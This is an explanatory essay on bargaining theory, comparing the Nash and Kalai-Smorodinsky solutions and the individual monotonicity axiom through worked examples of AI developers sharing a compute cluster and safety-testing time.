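# Individual monotonicity and the fair division of shared compute and AI safety-testing capacity

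## How is sharing compute or testing capacity a bargaining problem?

Individual monotonicity is a fairness condition from bargaining theory, the part of game theory about how parties divide the gains from cooperating. If a party's options improve while the best the others could hope for stays the same, that party must not end up with less. Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky built a division rule around this condition in 1975 because the best-known rule at the time, which John Nash had proposed in 1950, can violate it. Nash had in mind negotiations such as those between an employer and a labor union, but the same mathematics applies to AI developers who share scarce compute or testing capacity.

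Suppose that two developers, A and B, train their models on one shared cluster and, before each release, queue for the same team of safety testers. Neither can have everything it wants, so they settle on some division. Then the operator adds machines, A rewrites its software to get more out of each machine, or a third developer joins. To know what each can expect after such a change, A and B need a rule that assigns a division to every situation that could arise, rather than a one-off compromise. Anyone can then use the rule to compare what a developer gets before and after a change.

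### The model on one example

Nash (1950) reduced a negotiation to a set of points on a graph in *The Bargaining Problem*. Kıbrıs (2008) breaks this process into steps in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*. The analyst lists every possible agreement, determines what happens if the parties don't agree, measures how much each party values each outcome, and plots those values.

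Suppose A and B can split a single pool of compute in any proportion. The graph shows their utilities, or payoffs, in a narrow technical sense. A's payoff is set at 0 for no compute and 1 for the whole pool. Its payoff for half the pool is the probability p at which A is indifferent between getting half for certain and taking a gamble that gives it the whole pool with probability p and nothing otherwise. If p is 0.5 for half the pool, and likewise matches every other share, A's payoff equals its share. For now, we assume the same is true of B.

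On a graph with A's payoff on the horizontal axis and B's on the vertical axis, the divisions that use the whole pool form a straight line from (1, 0), where A has everything, to (0, 1), where B does. Divisions below the line leave some machines idle. Together, these points form a triangle called the feasible set, which contains every combination of payoffs the developers can reach by dividing the pool. The points on the sloping edge are Pareto efficient, meaning that neither developer can do better without the other doing worse. The corner at (0, 0) is the disagreement point, which shows what each developer gets if they agree on nothing. The ideal point, (1, 1), combines each developer's highest possible payoff. It lies outside the triangle because they cannot both have the whole pool.

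The edge bows outward if B gains more from its first machines than from later ones. For example, B's payoff might be the square root of its share, so that a quarter of the pool is worth 0.5 to B and half is worth about 0.71. The ideal point stays at (1, 1).

Theorists usually assume that the feasible set is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two points in the set stays inside it. Suppose the testers have time for only one model before both developers want to launch. The only sensible outcomes are then (1, 0) and (0, 1). If the developers agree to toss a coin, each has an expected payoff of 0.5, and by varying the odds they can reach every point on the line between those outcomes. Nash justified convexity this way, since a lottery over available agreements is itself an available agreement. Kapeller and Steinerberger (2017), in *Stability, Fairness and Random Walks in the Bargaining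 Problem*, justify it instead by repetition, with binding contracts under which the parties take turns. This suits clusters well, because a training run that needs 80% of the machines gets nothing from a permanent half but may do fine with the whole cluster every other week.

Mariotti points out in *Fair Bargains* that the set will not be convex if the parties cannot or will not randomize, or if they do not value gambles at their expected utility. This is more likely with testing capacity than with compute, because a developer that loses the coin toss still has an untested model and a launch date, and alternating only helps if slots come up often enough. In *Nonconvex bargaining problems*, Xu and Yoshihara (2020) survey versions of the theory that cover such cases.

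### What happens if there is no agreement

The disagreement point matters because, as Kıbrıs stresses, an agreement needs everyone's consent and any party can bring about disagreement alone. So no developer will accept less than its disagreement payoff, which depends on the facts of the case.

The simplest possibility is no access, as in the triangle above. Another is that a developer falls back on its own hardware. Suppose A has an older cluster, worth 0.3 to it, which it would retire if it joined the pool. The disagreement point then moves to (0.3, 0). A would reject any division that left it below 0.3, so B's best possible payoff falls to 0.7 and the ideal point becomes (1, 0.7).

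In Nash's own worked example of such a problem, two men, Bill and Jack, barter small goods, and each keeps what he has if they fail to agree. In one possible swap, Bill gives a book, a whip, a ball and a bat for Jack's pen, toy and knife, which leaves Bill 12 units of utility better off and Jack 5.

A third candidate is an equal split, which a consortium might write into its founding contract as the default. If there is one uniform pool, this leaves nothing to negotiate, because half each is already Pareto efficient and the theory requires at least one agreement that both sides prefer to disagreement. An equal split is a useful starting point when there are two resources and the developers value them differently. Suppose A gets 0.8 of its total value from compute and 0.2 from testers' time, and B gets the reverse. An equal split of both resources gives each developer a payoff of 0.5. If A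 takes all the compute and B takes all the testers' time, each gets 0.8.

### Symmetry and scale invariance

Two conditions, Pareto efficiency and symmetry, appear in nearly every part of the theory. Symmetry requires that developers in identical positions get identical payoffs. In the triangle, the two conditions together give each developer half the pool. Nash took symmetry to mean that the two sides bargain equally well. As a principle of fairness, it means only that a developer's name should not affect its share.

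Two parties can look identically placed on the graph when they are not, because the graph records only payoffs. De Clippel (2009), in *Axiomatic Bargaining on Economic Environments with Lotteries*, constructs several different problems that produce the same graph. In one, two people who do not mind risk can share up to $4, and $2 each is the obvious answer. In another, the first person can receive up to $16 and the second up to $4, but the first person's payoff is a quarter of the dollar amount, so equal payoffs mean $8 for the first person and $2 for the second. De Clippel concludes that theorists should not simply assume that payoffs contain all the relevant information. When a cluster is shared, someone therefore has to check which physical division lies behind a pair of equal payoffs.

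Scale invariance requires that the chosen division stay the same when the units or zero point of one developer's utility change. Kapeller and Steinerberger compare this to weighing a cake in kilograms or pounds. The condition follows from how the analyst measured utility. The gambles fix where half the pool falls between nothing and everything, but the analyst chose the endpoint labels 0 and 1 arbitrarily and could have used 0 and 2. For the same reason, nobody can infer from the 12 and the 5 in the barter example that Bill did better than Jack.

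A rule that ignores this can go badly wrong. Suppose A's scale is relabeled to run from 0 to 2 and nothing else changes. A rule that equalizes the raw numbers now gives A a third of the pool instead of half, and B two-thirds, so each has a payoff of 2/3. Kıbrıs obtains the same figures in an example about tariffs. A rule that maximizes the sum of the numbers would give A the entire pool.

To compare the developers directly on a common scale, an arbitrator would need information that nobody supplies in practice. Mariotti accepts that such comparisons make sense in principle. If an arbitrator knew that one neighbor gained twice as much from playing the trumpet as the other did from playing the drums, he thinks that knowledge should be used. Rachmilevitch (2012), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, adds an argument from justice against them, which is that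 when payoffs stand for willingness to pay, a party's share should not depend on how intensely the other party wants the good. A developer with rich investors will put a higher price on every machine-hour than a university group will, and many people would not want that to settle the division.

A drawback of a scale-invariant rule is that it leaves out differences in stakes, even when the comparison is fairly obvious. For example, one developer may want the testers for a model that is about to reach millions of people, while the other wants them for an internal prototype.

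### Four changes that a rule must handle

The first change is an improvement in one developer's options. If A's new software doubles its payoff at every possible share, the change is equivalent to a change of units, so a scale-invariant rule keeps the same physical split and A gets the whole benefit. But an improvement can also be uneven. For example, half the pool might now be worth 0.7 to A instead of 0.5, while the whole pool is still worth 1. The edge of the feasible set then bulges outward in the middle, while B's best possible payoff is still 1. It is no longer obvious which split the developers should agree on, and individual monotonicity is about cases like this one.

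How a larger pool affects payoffs depends on who can use the added machines. Suppose the cluster grows from 100 machines to 150, and each developer gets a payoff of 1 for every 100 machines it uses. If both developers can use all 150, each developer's best possible payoff rises to 1.5. But if B's work never occupies more than 100 machines, only A's best possible payoff rises, and on the graph the purchase looks like an improvement in A's options alone. A promise that nobody loses when the operator buys hardware is therefore different from one stated in terms of possible payoffs.

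When a newcomer arrives and the pool stays the same, somebody has to give something up. *The Fair Division of a Fixed Supply Among a Growing Population* states the natural demand that everybody should contribute if supporting an additional party requires sacrifices. At the very least, none of the earlier members should gain from the arrival.

Finally, an outside option can change while the pool and the developers' uses for it stay the same. When A acquires its older cluster and the disagreement point moves from (0, 0) to (0.3, 0), both the Nash solution and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution raise A's share of the pool from 50% to 65%. *Monotonicity of bargaining solutions with respect to the disagreement point* (1987) shows that, under the best-known rules, a party whose disagreement payoff rises gets more, though other parties may gain too. With two developers and an efficient division, A's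 gain has to come from B, but with three, A's better fallback could also leave B with more and the third with less. Thomson (2022), in *On the axiomatic theory of bargaining*, therefore separates conditions on how a change affects the party concerned from conditions on how it affects everyone else.

### Fair division or prediction

Kıbrıs describes a bargaining rule as either a recommendation that an arbitrator would prescribe or a forecast of what negotiators will actually agree on. Nash mainly wanted a forecast. He assumed highly rational bargainers with equal skill and full knowledge of each other's tastes, and asked how much satisfaction each should expect. But he called the result a "fair bargain", and writers have mixed the two readings ever since. For example, INET's *Thirteen Ways to Split a Cake*, which summarizes a textbook treatment, has an arbitrator distribute the surplus so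 that it "fairly" reflects each side's bargaining strength.

The forecasting side has its own research agenda, the Nash program, which tries to connect rules derived from axioms with the outcomes of explicit games of offers and counteroffers. Serrano (2020) surveys it in *Sixty-Seven Years of the Nash Program*. On the fairness side, Mariotti quotes the game theorist Ken Binmore, who thinks that treating Nash's axioms as criteria for fair arbitration is a misunderstanding. Mariotti agrees about the axioms but argues that the Nash solution can be defended as fair on other grounds. Some philosophers doubt that bargaining theory is a good guide to distributive justice. Scanlon (1986), in *Equality of Resources and Equality of Welfare*, broadly accepts the economist John Roemer's criticisms of using it that way.

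Reading a bargaining solution as a forecast can conflict with reading it as a recommendation when a party is averse to risk. In the earlier case, B's payoff is the square root of its share. If that curve reflects caution, B would rather have a certain quarter of the pool than a 45% chance of all of it. The Nash solution then gives B only a third of the pool, and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution about 38%. This is plausible as a forecast, since a cautious negotiator settles for less, but odd as a recommendation, because B's caution is no obvious reason to give it fewer machines.

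Forecasters and arbitrators also treat the disagreement point differently. A forecaster has to take A's older cluster as given, and it gains A an extra 15% of the pool in bargaining. An arbitrator, such as the operator of the shared cluster, could decide that private hardware does not count, set the disagreement point at no access for everybody, and split the pool in half. A would still have reason to join, because half the pool is worth 0.5 to it and the old cluster only 0.3.

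## How does the Nash solution divide a pool, and who can lose when options improve?

Once the disagreement point is settled, the Nash solution takes one calculation. For each feasible division, subtract each developer's disagreement payoff from what the division would give it, then multiply the two gains. The solution is the division with the largest product. If a division gives the developers x_A and x_B, and disagreement gives them d_A and d_B, the quantity to maximize is

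(x_A − d_A) × (x_B − d_B).

When two developers share one pool and their payoffs equal their shares, the Nash product is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for an equal split and only 0.24 for a 60–40 split. If developer A can fall back on an older cluster worth 0.3, the product becomes (x_A − 0.3) × x_B. It peaks at a 65–35 split in A's favor, where each developer gains 0.35 over disagreement.

Serrano and Shimomura, in *Beyond Nash Bargaining Theory*, describe the same point in percentages. With disagreement payoffs set to zero, the Nash solution is the point on the frontier (the efficient edge of the feasible set) where 1% of one party's payoff trades for 1% of the other's. If B's payoff is the square root of its share, then at an equal split, moving 1% of A's machines to B lowers A's payoff by 1% but raises B's by only about 0.5%, so moving machines from B to A increases the product of their payoffs. When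 A has two-thirds of the pool, moving 1% of its machines to B raises B's payoff by about 1%, and the product is at its maximum.

### The four axioms

Nash started with conditions that a solution should meet and proved that only the product meets them. Later writers count four conditions: Pareto efficiency, symmetry, scale invariance and independence of irrelevant alternatives. Nash listed only three, because he built scale invariance into the way he set up utilities.

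Independence of irrelevant alternatives requires that if the developers would choose a certain division from a set of options, they would still choose it after some of the other options are removed.

The product rule meets three of the conditions. Raising one developer's payoff without lowering the other's raises the product, so the maximum is efficient. Doubling the numbers that measure A's payoff doubles every product and leaves their order unchanged. Removing options with smaller products does not change which option has the largest.

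Proving symmetry also requires showing that only one division maximizes the product. The divisions (0.4, 0.9) and (0.9, 0.4) both have a product of 0.36, but a coin toss between them gives each developer an expected payoff of 0.65, for a product of about 0.42. A coin toss between any two divisions that tie also raises the product, so two divisions can't share the maximum. If the developers are in identical positions, an unequal division would tie with its mirror image, so the division with the highest product must give both the same payoff.

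Kıbrıs notes that without symmetry, the other axioms lead to a family of weighted Nash solutions, which raise each developer's gain to a power before multiplying. A consortium might want a weighted solution if A had paid for two-thirds of the cluster. Powers of 2/3 for A and 1/3 for B would give A two-thirds of a single uniform pool.

### Why no other rule satisfies them

The harder half of the proof shows that any rule that satisfies the four axioms must pick the division with the largest product.

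We first set both disagreement payoffs to 0 and choose units that put the division with the largest product of payoffs at (1, 1). In the square-root case, this division is originally at (0.667, 0.577), so we multiply A's payoffs by 1.5 and B's by about 1.73. The rule still picks the same physical division because it is scale invariant.

After this change, no feasible point has payoffs that add up to more than 2. Suppose there were one, at (1 + p, 1 + q) with p + q greater than 0. Because the set is convex, it also contains every point on the straight line from (1, 1) to that point. A fraction t of the way along, the product is

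(1 + tp)(1 + tq) = 1 + t(p + q) + t²pq.

When t is tiny, the last term is too small to matter and the product is greater than 1. But 1 is the largest product in the set, so no such point exists.

If we leave out points that put someone below the disagreement payoff, the feasible set therefore fits inside a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2). The triangle is symmetric between A and B, so symmetry and efficiency require the rule to choose (1, 1) from it. Nash used a large square with one side along the line through (2, 0) and (0, 2), which works equally well.

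The actual feasible set lies inside this triangle and contains (1, 1), so independence of irrelevant alternatives requires the rule to choose (1, 1) from it as well. Undoing the rescaling turns (1, 1) back into the division with the largest product, which completes the proof.

The triangle includes payoff combinations that the cluster cannot deliver. In the square-root case, A's best rescaled payoff is 1.5 and B's is about 1.73, but each could reach 2 in the triangle. The proof therefore finds the solution for a hypothetical pool with more options, and only the last axiom justifies applying that solution to the real pool.

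### Are the removed alternatives irrelevant?

Nash defended the axiom by arguing that if two rational parties would settle on a certain division, they should be willing to agree in advance not to pursue some of the other divisions. This agreement removes options but gives neither party a reason to change the outcome.

He later added that there should be no "action at a distance", meaning that remote parts of the feasible set should not influence the choice. Serrano and Shimomura think this justifies a stronger condition, that the choice depend only on the disagreement point and the slope of the frontier at the chosen division. They see an advantage in how little information this requires. On a cluster, an operator could test a division by asking about small trades around it, without estimating what B could achieve with every machine.

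Still, Nash had some misgivings about the axiom by 1953, according to *On the axiomatic theory of bargaining*. That survey calls it "contraction independence" because the usual name implies that the removed options are irrelevant. It also cites the game theorists Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa's 1957 criticism that the removed options may matter much more to one party than to the other.

For example, suppose A and B split a single pool equally, and then the operator forbids B to use more than half of it. The equal split is still available, so the Nash solution does not change. But B now gets the most it can, while A gets only half of its maximum. On this view, A should now get more. The argument is perhaps more persuasive in reverse. If the developers had agreed on a division under the cap and then learned there was no cap, B could reasonably ask for a larger share.

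One reply is that B never had a real chance of getting the whole pool, because A would have done just as well by refusing to agree. Luce and Raiffa themselves came to accept this reply for bargaining problems. But it is weaker for less extreme options, such as a 60–40 split in B's favor, which the cap also rules out even though A would have preferred it to no access.

The objection is also less appealing if we consider machines instead of payoffs, because each developer still has half the cluster. Moving machines to A because of the cap would penalize B a second time for a limit that the operator imposed.

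The graph also doesn't show whether anyone has removed an option. If B's software cannot use more than half the machines, the graph looks the same as it does under the cap, but every physical division is still available. Nash's argument about promising to leave options aside does not cover this case. De Clippel therefore restates the axiom so that it applies only when actual agreements become unavailable and preferences stay the same. He recovers Nash's uniqueness result by adding other conditions, including one that preferences about unavailable outcomes must not affect the choice.

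Xu and Yoshihara (2004), in *A New Insight into Three Bargaining Solutions in Convex Problems*, use a weaker version of Nash's axiom that applies only when the ideal point, which gives each developer its best possible payoff, is unchanged. It does not apply to the cap, because the cap lowers B's best possible payoff from 1 to 0.5. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution satisfies this weaker axiom but not Nash's original. The dispute is therefore largely over whether a developer's best possible payoff should count when dividing the pool, even though the developer will never receive it.

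### An upgrade that leaves one developer worse off

*A Solution to Bargaining Problem on Divisible Goods* (Deng, 2014) presents the example Kalai and Smorodinsky used to question the Nash solution as a division of two goods. On a cluster, the goods could be two partitions, or blocks of machines. The scheduler can divide the time on each partition in any proportion, but it cannot assign the machines within a partition separately.

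The first partition is worth 0.75 to A and 0.25 to B, and the second is worth 0.25 to A and 0.75 to B. If A takes the first and B takes the second, each gets 0.75. The frontier runs from (0, 1) through (0.75, 0.75) to (1, 0), and the Nash solution is the middle point.

A scheduler upgrade then lets the operator move some machines from the second partition to the first. These machines are worth 0.25 to A and 0.05 to B. The first partition is now worth 1 to A and 0.3 to B, and the second is worth nothing to A and 0.7 to B. The new frontier runs in a straight line from (0, 1) to (1, 0.7) and then drops to (1, 0).

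| A's payoff | Most that B could get before | Most that B can get after |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.775 |
| 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.70 |

For any amount A gets, B can now get at least as much as before. But the Nash solution moves to (1, 0.7), so A gains 0.25 and B loses 0.05. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution would give each of them about 0.77.

Before the upgrade, giving A another 1% would have meant a 3% loss for B, so the product was highest at (0.75, 0.75). After the upgrade, the developers could move to (0.75, 0.775), where the product is about 0.58. But from there, B loses only about 0.3% when A gains another 1%. That loss rises to just 0.43% by the time A has everything it can use, so the product keeps growing until it reaches 0.7 at (1, 0.7). The formula doesn't include what B had before the upgrade. B had stayed at 0.75 only because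 further gains for A would have caused B such large losses, and the upgrade made those losses much smaller.

Deng also considers an operator that can split the second partition in different ways. Suppose the scheduler can now assign one group of that partition's machines separately. This group is always worth 0.25 to A, and A cannot use the remaining machines. The outcome depends on how much the group is worth to B.

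| Worth of the group to B | A's payoff under Nash | B's payoff under Nash |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.20 | 0.84 | 0.68 |
| 0.15 | 1 | 0.60 |
| 0.083 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 0.05 | 1 | 0.70 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.75 |

B does worst when the group is worth 0.15 to it, because it then loses the whole group and with it a fifth of its payoff. In the first four rows, (0.75, 0.75) is still available and efficient, so any loss to B in those rows is not needed to avoid waste.

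Many improvements hurt nobody under the Nash solution. In the earlier example, software makes half the pool worth 0.7 to A instead of 0.5, and the Nash solution is still an equal split. A gets the entire benefit, and B's payoff stays the same.

By the uniqueness result, no other rule can protect B in the partition example and still satisfy Nash's axioms. A second proof, by Xu and Yoshihara, works by contradiction and helps show where such a rule would fail. Suppose the rule picks (0.75, 0.775) after the upgrade.

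We first remove everything except that point, the Nash point (1, 0.7), lotteries between them, and divisions that waste some of what they offer. By independence of irrelevant alternatives, the rule's choice stays the same. We then rescale B's payoffs so that the two points become (0.75, 1.107) and (1, 1), and add the mirror image of the first point, (1.107, 0.75), along with the lotteries this makes possible. The set is now symmetric and (1, 1) is efficient, so the rule must choose it. If we remove the mirror image again, (1, 1) must remain the choice by independence of irrelevant alternatives, which contradicts the starting assumption.

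Protecting B therefore requires giving up at least one of the four axioms. Kalai and Smorodinsky gave up independence of irrelevant alternatives.

The operator could also avoid this problem by letting the developers pay each other. Nash showed that when money is a common measure of utility, the solution gives both sides the same money profit. If one unit of payoff is worth the same money to A and B, the upgrade raises their combined payoff from 1.5 to 1.7. A would take the first partition and pay B the equivalent of 0.15, leaving each with 0.85. If the operator forbids such payments, B has good reason to oppose an upgrade that could benefit both.

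### Proportional fairness and equal budgets

Network engineers call the product formula proportional fairness. They usually maximize the sum of the logarithms of the payoffs, which gives the same division as maximizing the product. Chen and Hooker (2020), in *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in an Optimization Model*, report that engineers often use proportional fairness to allocate bandwidth in telecommunication networks and to time traffic signals.

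A division is proportionally fair if switching to any other feasible division would produce percentage changes that add up to zero or less. After the scheduler upgrade, if the division moved from (1, 0.7) to (0.75, 0.775), A would lose 25% and B would gain only about 11%. So proportional fairness also leaves B worse off than before the upgrade.

The two rules coincide if the engineers use the same payoffs as the bargainers and measure them from the disagreement point. They can differ if the engineers count machines instead of payoffs. In the square-root case, proportional fairness applied to machines gives each developer half the pool, while the Nash solution gives B a third. The rules can also differ if the engineers ignore a developer's fallback. Chen and Hooker object to counting fallbacks automatically, because an unfair starting point can lead to an unfair outcome even if the bargaining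 is rational.

Proportional fairness belongs to a family of rules with an adjustable parameter, alpha. An alpha of 0 maximizes total payoff, an alpha of 1 gives proportional fairness, and very high values favor whoever has the least. In the partition example, B gets at least its old payoff of 0.75 only if alpha exceeds about 11, so a modest shift toward equality would not fix the problem. Chen and Hooker point out that it is hard to say what value of alpha is right for a given application.

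The Nash solution also has a market version, called competitive equilibrium from equal incomes. Each developer gets 100 tokens that can only buy cluster time, and prices adjust until the developers want to buy exactly what is available. Before the upgrade, each partition costs 100 tokens, so A buys the first and B buys the second. After the upgrade, the prices and purchases are the same, but the second partition no longer includes the machines worth 0.05 to B. The payoffs are again (1, 0.7), so B still loses from the upgrade despite having an equal budget.

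The market and the Nash solution give the same division if developers get no access when they fail to agree and each developer's payoff doubles whenever its bundle of resources doubles. The second condition holds for developers that need resources in fixed proportions, such as one CPU with every four gigabytes of memory.

We can see why by pricing each resource at the percentage by which a little more of it would raise its user's payoff under the Nash solution. No other developer can gain a higher percentage from that resource, or moving some of it to them would raise the product of payoffs, which the Nash solution already maximizes. So at these prices, no developer can buy a better bundle with the same money. If payoffs grow in proportion to bundles, the percentages add up to 100 over everything a developer holds, so every bundle costs the same.

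In the square-root case, B's percentages add up to only 50. The Nash solution treats B as if it had half of A's budget, so B gets a third of the pool. A market with equal budgets would give B half and would also ignore A's older cluster. An operator who thinks neither caution nor private hardware should affect shares therefore has a reason to prefer equal budgets to the Nash solution.

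## What does individual monotonicity require, and why does it lead to the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution?

In *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975) proved that exactly one bargaining rule for two parties satisfies a set of four axioms. Three of the axioms, Pareto efficiency, symmetry and scale invariance, come from Nash. The fourth, individual monotonicity, replaces Nash's independence of irrelevant alternatives.

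The axiom compares two problems with the same disagreement point, such as a cluster before and after an upgrade. For each payoff x that A might receive, let g(x) be the most that B can get at the same time before the change, and let h(x) be the most that B can get after it. Suppose that

- A's best possible payoff is the same before and after, and
- h(x) is at least as large as g(x) for every x.

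Then B must not get less after the change than before. The same condition with A and B swapped protects A.

The scheduler upgrade from the partition example meets both conditions. A's best possible payoff stays at 1, and for any payoff to A, B can get at least as much as before. The axiom therefore requires that B get at least its old 0.75, but the Nash solution gives it 0.7. B's best possible payoff also stays at 1, so the axiom guarantees A its old 0.75. These two guarantees limit the choice to the part of the new frontier between (0.75, 0.775) and (0.833, 0.75). The other axioms determine which of those points the rule picks.

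The condition about A's best possible payoff matters because, if developers can leave machines idle, raising h above g makes the feasible set larger, and a larger set can count as an improvement for either developer. Under the axiom, the ideal point determines whose improvement it is. B must not end up worse off if A's best possible payoff has not changed, and the same holds for A if B's has not changed. If both have risen, the axiom does not apply.

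### Equal fractions of the best possible gain

The rule that follows from these axioms gives each developer the same fraction of its best possible gain. If a_A and a_B are the developers' best possible payoffs, the solution is the highest feasible division for which

(x_A − d_A) / (a_A − d_A) = (x_B − d_B) / (a_B − d_B).

On the graph, we draw a straight line from the disagreement point to the ideal point and take the last feasible point on it. An operator could find this division by raising both fractions together from zero until the cluster cannot deliver any more.

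In the example where A can fall back on its older cluster, each developer can gain at most 0.7, and the line leaves the feasible set at (0.65, 0.35), where each gets half of its maximum gain. The Nash solution is the same point, as it is whenever the frontier is one straight line between the developers' best outcomes.

The two rules differ when an improvement is uneven. The new software makes half the pool worth 0.7 to A. Suppose A's payoff rises in a straight line from there to 1 for the whole pool. The Nash solution keeps the equal split, but the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each developer a payoff of about 0.58, which requires the operator to move a sixth of A's machines to B. A is still better off than before it rewrote the software, but some developers will see this as a penalty for improving their software.

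Others proposed the rule before Kalai and Smorodinsky did. According to Roth, in *An Impossibility Result Concerning n-Person Bargaining Games*, Howard Raiffa suggested it in 1953 as a method for an impartial arbitrator, and H. W. Crott proposed it again in 1971 based on experiments. Roth thinks of the ideal point as the parties' potential aspirations. *Kalai-Smorodinsky Solution to Bargaining Problems* (2015), a set of notes on the original paper, describes the rule as equalizing the parties' "relative frustration", or how far each falls short of its best outcome.

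### Why the axioms allow only this rule

We first check that the rule satisfies the four axioms. Changing the units of A's payoff does not change the fraction of its best gain that A receives, so the rule is scale invariant. If the developers are in identical positions, their best possible gains are equal, so equal fractions give them equal payoffs.

To show that the rule is efficient, we can rescale the payoffs so that the disagreement point is (0, 0) and the ideal point is (1, 1). The rule then picks the highest feasible point (k, k) on the line between them. If k is 1, both developers get their best payoffs and neither can get more. Otherwise, suppose A could get more than k while B still got k. A lottery that usually selected this division, but occasionally gave B its best payoff, would give both developers more than k on average. This contradicts the choice of (k, k) as the highest feasible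 point on the line.

To prove individual monotonicity, suppose that B's options improve and A's best possible payoff stays the same, but B ends up with less. B's best possible payoff has not fallen, so B now gets a smaller fraction of it. A must get the same fraction of its own best possible payoff, which has not changed, so A has less too. But the old division is still available and would give both developers more, which contradicts efficiency.

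It is harder to show that no other rule satisfies the axioms. Demuynck (2026), in *Bargaining Solutions*, gives the full argument in four steps, starting with an arbitrary rule that satisfies them.

1. Rescale the payoffs as above, so that the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution is (k, k). Scale invariance means that the rule still picks the same physical division.
2. Build a smaller set with corners at (0, 0), (1, 0), (k, k) and (0, 1). Every point in it is feasible, because the corners are feasible and the actual set is convex. The smaller set is symmetric, and (k, k) is its only efficient point with equal payoffs, so the rule must choose (k, k) from it.
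3. Now return to the actual set. A's best possible payoff is 1 in both sets, and B's options are at least as good in the actual set, so B must get at least k. B's best possible payoff is also 1 in both, so by the same axiom A must get at least k.
4. Since (k, k) is efficient in the actual set, no other feasible division gives both developers at least k. The rule must therefore choose (k, k), and undoing the rescaling gives the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution.

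The second step assumes that (1, 0) and (0, 1) are feasible. On the upgraded cluster, B gets 0.7 when A gets its best payoff, so reaching (1, 0) means leaving B's machines idle. If the original set excludes such wasteful points, Demuynck adds them. Adding them doesn't change the ideal point, so neither developer can lose. The original choice is also still efficient, so the rule must keep it.

The Kalai-Smorodinsky proof compares the original problem with a smaller one made up entirely of divisions the cluster can deliver, whereas Nash's proof uses a larger, partly hypothetical problem. An operator who distrusts arguments about hypothetical options may prefer the Kalai-Smorodinsky proof, although the rule still depends on an ideal point that the cluster usually cannot deliver.

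The proof only compares feasible sets with the same ideal point. Roth points out that it therefore needs only a weaker axiom, restricted monotonicity, which says that nobody loses when the feasible set grows and the ideal point stays the same. For two developers, the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution is the only rule that satisfies this axiom and the other three. It also satisfies individual monotonicity, so anyone who accepts those four axioms has to accept individual monotonicity too. Roth also shows that with three or more parties, no rule on his full class of problems satisfies restricted monotonicity, efficiency and symmetry together.

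Even the efficiency axiom can be replaced. Roth derived the Nash solution by assuming that everyone gains something over disagreement, rather than assuming efficiency. *Efficiency-free characterizations of the Kalai-Smorodinsky bargaining solution* (2014) obtains analogous results for the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution.

### The partition upgrade again

Before the upgrade, the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution is (0.75, 0.75), the same as the Nash solution. After it, B can get 1 − 0.3x when A gets x. Setting the two payoffs equal gives each developer x = 1/1.3, or about 0.769, so both gain slightly.

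In this division, B keeps the whole second partition and also gets about 23% of the time on the first. That time is worth 0.23 to A and only 0.07 to B, so protecting B takes a lot from A. It also takes more than is needed to keep B from losing, since leaving B at exactly 0.75 would give A 0.833.

The difference is easier to see in Deng's variations, where the operator can assign one group of the second partition's machines separately. The group is worth 0.25 to A and varying amounts to B.

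| Worth of the group to B | Nash: A's payoff | Nash: B's payoff | Kalai-Smorodinsky: each developer's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.20 | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| 0.15 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| 0.083 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| 0.05 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.775 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.81 |

In the first four rows, the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution ignores the new flexibility completely. B loses nothing, but A gains nothing either, even when the group is worth three times as much to A as to B. (In the fifth row, each developer gets 0.775 instead of 0.769 because the operator can now assign the group separately from the first partition.)

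The last row is the hardest to defend. B has no use for the group, so the operator could give it to A. A would then have 1, B would still have 0.75, and nobody would have lost anything. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution instead requires A to give B a quarter of its time on the first partition. This transfer follows from applying all four axioms across every possible problem; individual monotonicity applied to the upgrade alone does not require it.

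### Who can still lose

In the partition examples, the axiom protects both developers from a loss because neither one's ideal payoff changes. If B's options improve in a way that raises B's ideal payoff, the axiom protects B but not A.

Suppose the operator caps B at half of a single uniform pool. The ideal point is (1, 0.5), and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives A two-thirds of the pool and B one-third. When the operator lifts the cap, the ideal point becomes (1, 1) and the solution becomes an equal split. A loses a sixth of the pool, even though every division available under the cap is still available and A's own software and hardware are unchanged. The Nash solution gives each developer half with or without the cap, so under it A loses nothing.

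Kıbrıs traces this kind of loss to the rule's sensitivity to the ideal point. The rule measures B's sacrifice against the best outcome B could have had. When that outcome improves, the same share of the pool means a bigger sacrifice for B, and A has to help make up for it.

A bystander's losses are limited. The developers could toss a coin to decide which of them gets its best outcome, which would give each at least half of its best possible gain on average. Both the Kalai-Smorodinsky and Nash solutions also give each developer at least half. So if A's best possible payoff stays at 1 and its disagreement payoff stays at 0, A gets at least 0.5 under either rule, however much B's options improve.

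### Should a payoff that nobody will receive count?

The disagreement point will occur if negotiations fail, but the ideal point usually can't occur, so letting it influence the division seems odd. Nalebuff (2019), in *A Perspective-Invariant Approach to Nash Bargaining*, acknowledges this difference but argues that the ideal point still "serves as a beacon and a boundary". Someone who receives an offer considers both what they would gain and what they would give up, and they need a best outcome to measure what they would give up.

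Nalebuff ran into this problem in one of his own negotiations. A partner 2,000 times the size of his company could save $5 million by buying ingredients more cheaply. The partner compared the two sides' gains. It wanted $4 million of the savings because money meant less to it, so it needed more to get the same benefit. Nalebuff's side compared sacrifices instead, and replied that if money meant so little to the partner, it could easily give up $4 million.

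His formal example is about sharing a serving of broccoli, but it applies equally well to a pool of compute. Suppose A can use only two-thirds of the pool, B can use all of it, and each developer's best payoff is 1. The Nash solution splits the pool equally, for payoffs of 0.75 to A and 0.5 to B. If we apply Nash's axioms to the developers' sacrifices instead of their gains, A gets only a third of the pool, and the payoffs are 0.5 and 0.67. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives A 40% of the pool and each developer a payoff of 0.6. Each also sacrifices 0.4, so the solution is the same whether we compare gains or sacrifices.

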